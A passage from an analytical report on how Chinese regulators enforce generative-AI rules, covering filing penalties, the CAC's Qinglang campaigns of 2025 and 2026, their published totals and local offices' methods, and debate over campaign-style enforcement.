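The absence of fines in the filing cases is weak evidence of how strict local offices want to be. The drafters of the Measures chose in 2023 not to include a fine, so officials may have had no power to impose one on an unfiled service. The labelling case against CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI is stronger evidence, because the Cybersecurity Law allowed a fine and TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reports none. Officials there seem to have chosen to be lenient with large companies that could fix the fault quickly.

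A fine often costs a small operator less than closing until it has filed, which is the main objection to calling this lenient. Suppose a two-person company earns 40,000 yuan a month from a writing chatbot, and filing takes it four months. Closing the chatbot for that long would cost it 160,000 yuan in sales. The maximum fine in the April 2023 draft was 100,000 yuan, and Shangyun paid less than 63,000. The company would be better off paying either amount if it could then stay open. CapCut, by contrast, could add its labels and keep operating.

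The order is even harsher for a reseller of a foreign model, which cannot file and then resume the service. The Nanchuan studio had to give up ChatGPT permanently or break the rules again, so "lenient" is a poor description of how such a business is treated. Zhang's argument still largely holds, because it concerns the state's attitude to an industry it wants to grow, and reselling an American chatbot contributes little to that growth.

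The effect of a closure also depends on how easily the operator can start again. The Nanchuan studio had more than ten websites, and in the Boheng case the market regulator said the imitation site had been simple and quick to build. An operator like that may lose only a few days' sales before it reopens under another name. In that case, a fine on the company would hurt more than the loss of one site. Shanghai's reinspection of 26 websites suggests that its officials also worried about operators starting again.

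## The Qinglang campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Shanghai's operation in the spring of 2025 was part of a national Qinglang campaign. The CAC runs a series of these campaigns every year, each on a different kind of online misconduct. In February 2025 it made AI misuse a central focus of that year's series, according to China Daily (2025). It launched campaigns specifically about AI on 30 April 2025 and 30 April 2026.

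### How a campaign works

A campaign starts with a notice in which the CAC names the problems to tackle and sets a deadline. The CAC sends the notice down through the Party's side of the bureaucracy. Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026) translates the notice for a different campaign, about malicious publicity against companies. The CAC addressed that notice to the Party cyberspace office of every province and set a two-month deadline. The AI campaigns had three months in 2025 and four in 2026. Their published notices describe the problems in detail but set no numerical quotas.

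The notice does not create new offences or penalties. An unfiled chatbot breaches Article 17 of the Measures whether or not a campaign is running, and a local office still needs Article 21 or another law to penalise it. But many more people look for unfiled chatbots during a campaign.

Local offices inspect services in their area and press platforms to search their own services. In 2026 the CAC told the offices to make platforms carry out "self-inspection and self-correction", according to GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, an English version of the notice. Platforms do most of the searching because they hold the content and have the software to scan it, whereas a local office could not read millions of posts in two months.

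The public can also report violations. In June 2026 the CAC's reporting centre began taking complaints about AI through its hotline, website, app and social media accounts. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* lists 14 categories of complaint, starting with failure to file or register. These match the 14 problems in the campaign notice.

The CAC publishes totals and a selection of cases at the end of a phase. The totals are usually the only national figures available.

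### The 2025 campaign

The first phase dealt mainly with AI products and the companies behind them. Wininger, in *China Launches Special Campaign to "Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse of AI"*, translates the CAC's six targets:

1. Illegal AI products, including those whose providers had not filed or registered, "one-click undressing" tools, and tools that cloned a person's face or voice without consent.
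2. Tutorials on using illegal AI products, and the sale or promotion of such products.
3. Poorly managed training data, such as false, infringing or illegally obtained material.
4. Weak security, such as a lack of content review or regular self-assessments.
5. Missing labels on AI-generated content.
6. Inadequate safeguards in products that answer questions about medicine or finance, or that serve minors.

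The last target covered products that had already completed registration, so a provider could register a product and still face action in the same phase.

In the second phase, the CAC turned to content and conduct. Its seven targets were rumours, other false information, pornographic and vulgar material, impersonation, paid posting with AI-run accounts, non-compliant AI services and harm to minors. The non-compliant services included counterfeit and "shell" sites and apps. "Shell" usually refers to products that put a new interface on someone else's model, so a reseller of ChatGPT could have been a target in either phase.

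The CAC published first-phase results on 20 June 2025. It had handled more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 items of content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts. According to Xinhua, it had also told local offices to cut off the marketing and traffic of non-compliant products. *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) reports that more than 4,800 items, such as tutorials and advertisements, were dealt with on the social media platform Weibo alone.

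The CAC does not seem to have published final results for the 2025 campaign. The Next Web still gave only the June figures when it looked back on the campaign a year later. The second phase had seven targets of its own, and the June figures do not show how many products, posts or accounts it affected.

### The 2026 campaign

In 2026 the CAC made failure to file or register the first target in its own right, instead of combining it with undressing and cloning tools. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) also lists it first. The CAC kept training data, platform security and labelling as first-phase targets and added three:

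- data poisoning, which includes tampering with training data and planting marketing material where chatbots will pick it up;
- the use of AI for cyberattacks, data theft and other illegal activities;
- poor supervision of open-source models and datasets.

The second phase again covered false information, impersonation, vulgar and violent content, harm to minors, paid posting and non-compliant services. It added AI content that distorts classic works or has no coherent meaning, which Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) calls "digital swill". Xinhua's short report on the launch opens with disinformation and mentions model registration only near the end, although filing came first on the CAC's list.

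The table gives the published results. "Handled" translates *chuzhi*, which covers any action from a correction to a closure.

| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Products handled | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | over 960,000 | over 6 million | over 5.61 million |
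| Accounts acted against | over 3,700 | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |
| AI goods taken off sale | not given | over 1,300 | not given |
| Open-source datasets taken down | not given | 9 | not given |

Two of the September figures are lower than the July figures, so the September figures must cover only the second phase, although the CAC described them as cumulative. Adding the two phases gives about 16,400 products and 75,000 accounts for the whole campaign, though some products or accounts could be counted twice.

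### What local offices did differently

The CAC's two notices of 2026, which Xinhua republished in Chinese, describe the work of several local offices.

| Local office | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Combined platforms' self-checks with routine patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips; had apps and accounts taken down | Had platforms update their review methods to catch new variants of banned content |
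| Shanghai | Set different requirements for different types of platform; had them improve their reporting systems | Pressed platforms to inspect themselves; published an information pack on AI risks |
| Zhejiang | Examined models' content review, training data and exposure to poisoning; required fixes such as frequent retesting | Gave major platforms individual compliance advice; penalised a batch of apps with serious problems |
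| Jiangsu | Opened a reporting channel for five kinds of violation | Not described |
| Guangdong | Brought several departments together; used technical patrols, manual rechecks, site visits and regulatory interviews | Met major platforms and supervised corrections at individual apps |

Zhejiang's approach was the most technical, perhaps because the companies it supervises include Alibaba and DeepSeek, both headquartered in the provincial capital, Hangzhou. Retesting a model after each change makes sense for a developer but would do little at a small company that only passes questions to somebody else's model.

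Jiangsu relied more on the public, which works best for violations that users can see, such as a missing label or a missing filing number, which operators must display. Poisoned training data is much harder to recognise. Beijing's reporting channel handled only 26 reports in the first phase of the 2025 campaign, so public complaints probably account for few of the products and posts in the totals. A single report can still lead officials to a service with many users.

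Beijing also had far more services to supervise than most offices, which gave it good reason to automate its screening. By January 2026 its developers had filed more than 200 models, 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

These descriptions are highlights that the CAC chose, so an office may have used methods that the table does not show. The CAC also did not give a total for each office, so the offices' results cannot be compared.

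### What the totals count

Some English and German reports make the 2026 results sound more severe than the CAC did. The CAC described 14,000 AI products as "handled", but MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) changes this to "removed". *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026), on the state portal China.org.cn, does the same in German. The CAC used *xiajia* ("taken off the shelves") for the AI goods and the datasets, and could have used it for the 14,000 products too if it had meant that all of them were gone. Many operators may have added a label or improved a filter and stayed online.

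Reports differ on what happened to the 3,700 accounts. Xinhua reported in June 2025 that the authorities had "shut down" the accounts, while Jiang's report for China Daily describes them as "handled", which could also mean that platforms muted them or limited their reach.

A "product" can be almost anything from a large website to a single chatbot character. In 2025 the category included mini-programs, web applications and AI agents. Suppose a platform deletes 2,000 user-made agents that produce sexual images, and a local office suspends one unfiled chatbot with a million users. The agents would add 2,000 to the total and the chatbot only one, though the chatbot may matter far more to the filing system.

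Judging by Shanghai's figures, agents made up much of the 2025 total. If the city counted its 2,700 agents, 820,000 posts and 1,400 accounts the same way as the CAC, it accounted for 77 percent of the products handled nationally, 85 percent of the content removed and 38 percent of the accounts. It seems unlikely that the rest of the country handled only about 800 products, so Shanghai may well have counted differently.

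Platforms in Zhejiang reported blocking or removing more than 25.5 million items, over 26 times the national total for content. But Zhejiang's figure included queries, so a chatbot that refused the same forbidden question a thousand times could add a thousand to the count even if nobody had published anything.

The national totals don't list unfiled services separately. The nearest figure is from Shanghai, where TechNode reports penalties against three services that had not met the registration requirements by June 2025. Shanghai announced its first penalties under the Measures that November, so the office may have used other rules in June, or opened cases then that it concluded later. Three is far fewer than the 2,700 agents removed, but an agent normally runs on its host platform's model and probably needs no filing of its own, so those removals are poor evidence of action against unfiled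 services.

### Why violations need not have risen fourfold

The number of products the CAC reported handling in the first phase rose from 3,500 in 2025 to 14,000 in 2026. Several things other than a rise in violations could explain the increase.

The 2025 and 2026 totals cover different lengths of time. The CAC published its 2025 results 51 days after that year's launch and its 2026 results 67 days after. That is about 69 products a day in 2025 and 209 in 2026, so the daily rate rose threefold, while the total rose fourfold.

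There were also many more services to inspect. Completed filings and registrations together grew from about 400 at the end of 2024 to almost 1,300 in February 2026, also roughly a threefold rise. These totals exclude services that had not followed the procedure, so they are only a rough guide to how many of those there were. Still, if the number of non-compliant services grew at the same pace, the share of services breaking the rules might hardly have changed.

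The rules also changed between the two campaigns. Mandatory labelling took effect in September 2025, so a product that was lawful in the spring of 2025 could be in breach a year later without any change to it. The new rules on AI companions, which The Next Web also mentions, cannot explain the rise because they took effect on 15 July 2026, after the CAC had published its first-phase results.

Officials and platforms also looked harder for violations. The CAC opened its national reporting channel in June 2026, and Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store. Both measures would have uncovered violations that nobody had looked for in 2025.

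In 2026, the number of products the CAC handled fell from 14,000 in the first phase to 2,400 in the second. This also does not mean that violations fell as sharply, because the CAC had shifted its focus to content and accounts, and the number of accounts it acted against nearly doubled.

### Whether campaigns are a good way to enforce the rules

Political scientists call this approach campaign-style enforcement, and much of the research on it in China concerns pollution. Critics argue that pressure is uneven and that offenders offend again once it eases. The best-known example is the APEC summit of November 2014, when the authorities closed factories around Beijing and took cars off the roads. The sky was blue during the summit, but the smog returned soon afterwards.

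The criticism that enforcement is uneven partly fits the AI campaigns. Both started on 30 April, so an operator could have guessed when the second would begin. But the authorities kept enforcing the rules between the two campaigns. Shanghai penalised unfiled services in November 2025. In February 2026 regulators announced that they had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). That is more than three times as many accounts as in the first phase of the 2025 campaign. However, this was another special drive, so it is weaker evidence of steady, routine enforcement than Shanghai's cases are.

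Pressure also seems to vary by place. Zhejiang's office gave companies individual advice, while Guangdong's called them in for interviews. Some of that variation is useful because the offices supervise different kinds of companies.

There is less evidence of relapse. The CAC targeted missing filings, labelling, impersonation and paid posting in both years, so the 2025 campaign did not end these problems. But the offenders in 2026 may have been new companies, or older ones that regulators missed in 2025. To measure relapse, officials would have to return to the same services months later and report how many had reoffended. Shanghai's reinspection of 26 websites came close to this, and most had apparently stayed within the rules.

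Relapse should also be less of a problem for filing than for pollution, because a factory can restart its furnaces as soon as the inspectors leave, but a company that has filed its model doesn't have to file it again every spring. Content is more like pollution, since a platform can delete a million posts in June and have another million by August. The CAC's totals of 6 million and 5.61 million items in consecutive phases fit that pattern.

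Another objection is that campaigns reward whatever is easiest to count. Deleting posts quickly produces large numbers, while proving that a company failed to make a required filing may take an official days and adds only one to the total. Platforms facing a deadline may also delete lawful material to be safe. The CAC did not report how many removals platforms later reversed, so the size of that problem is unknown.

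The first argument for campaigns is their speed and coordination. The CAC reported action against 14,000 products in a little over two months, and local offices could hardly match that pace by opening formal cases one at a time. A national campaign can also involve every province and the largest platforms at once. A district office in Chongqing can close a local website, but it cannot easily persuade Huawei to change how its app store checks developers.

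Some of the resulting changes could outlast the campaign, since a company that has paid for a new system has little reason to switch it off in September. In 2026 the developer Zhipu built a review model to catch users who start with innocent questions and steer towards forbidden ones, and DeepSeek added checks for abnormal material to its data collection. In the second phase, platforms including Douyin and Kuaishou expanded the collections of faces and voiceprints they use to detect impersonation. These accounts of what the companies did come from the CAC, which published no test results.

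Campaigns may also warn other companies to comply, and the filing figures offer a rough test of this. The CAC had completed 302 filings by the end of 2024 and 346 by March 2025, or about 15 a month between those dates. The average rose to about 38 a month from April to October 2025 and 68 in November and December, then fell to 24 in January and February 2026. Filing takes time, so a successful warning might produce a surge some months after the campaign. The figures are consistent with that effect, but a boom in new AI products would also produce a surge.

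The cases the CAC published in September 2026 were a poor warning to unfiled services. Six of the seven groups of cases in the notice, which Xinhua republished, concern social media accounts, including some that used AI to rewrite *Journey to the West* with lurid plots and some that faked disaster scenes. The seventh concerns AI agents with harmful content. None involves a missing filing, and the CAC partly masked every name. An operator deciding whether to file would have learned more from Chongqing's 2024 case against the Nanchuan studio.
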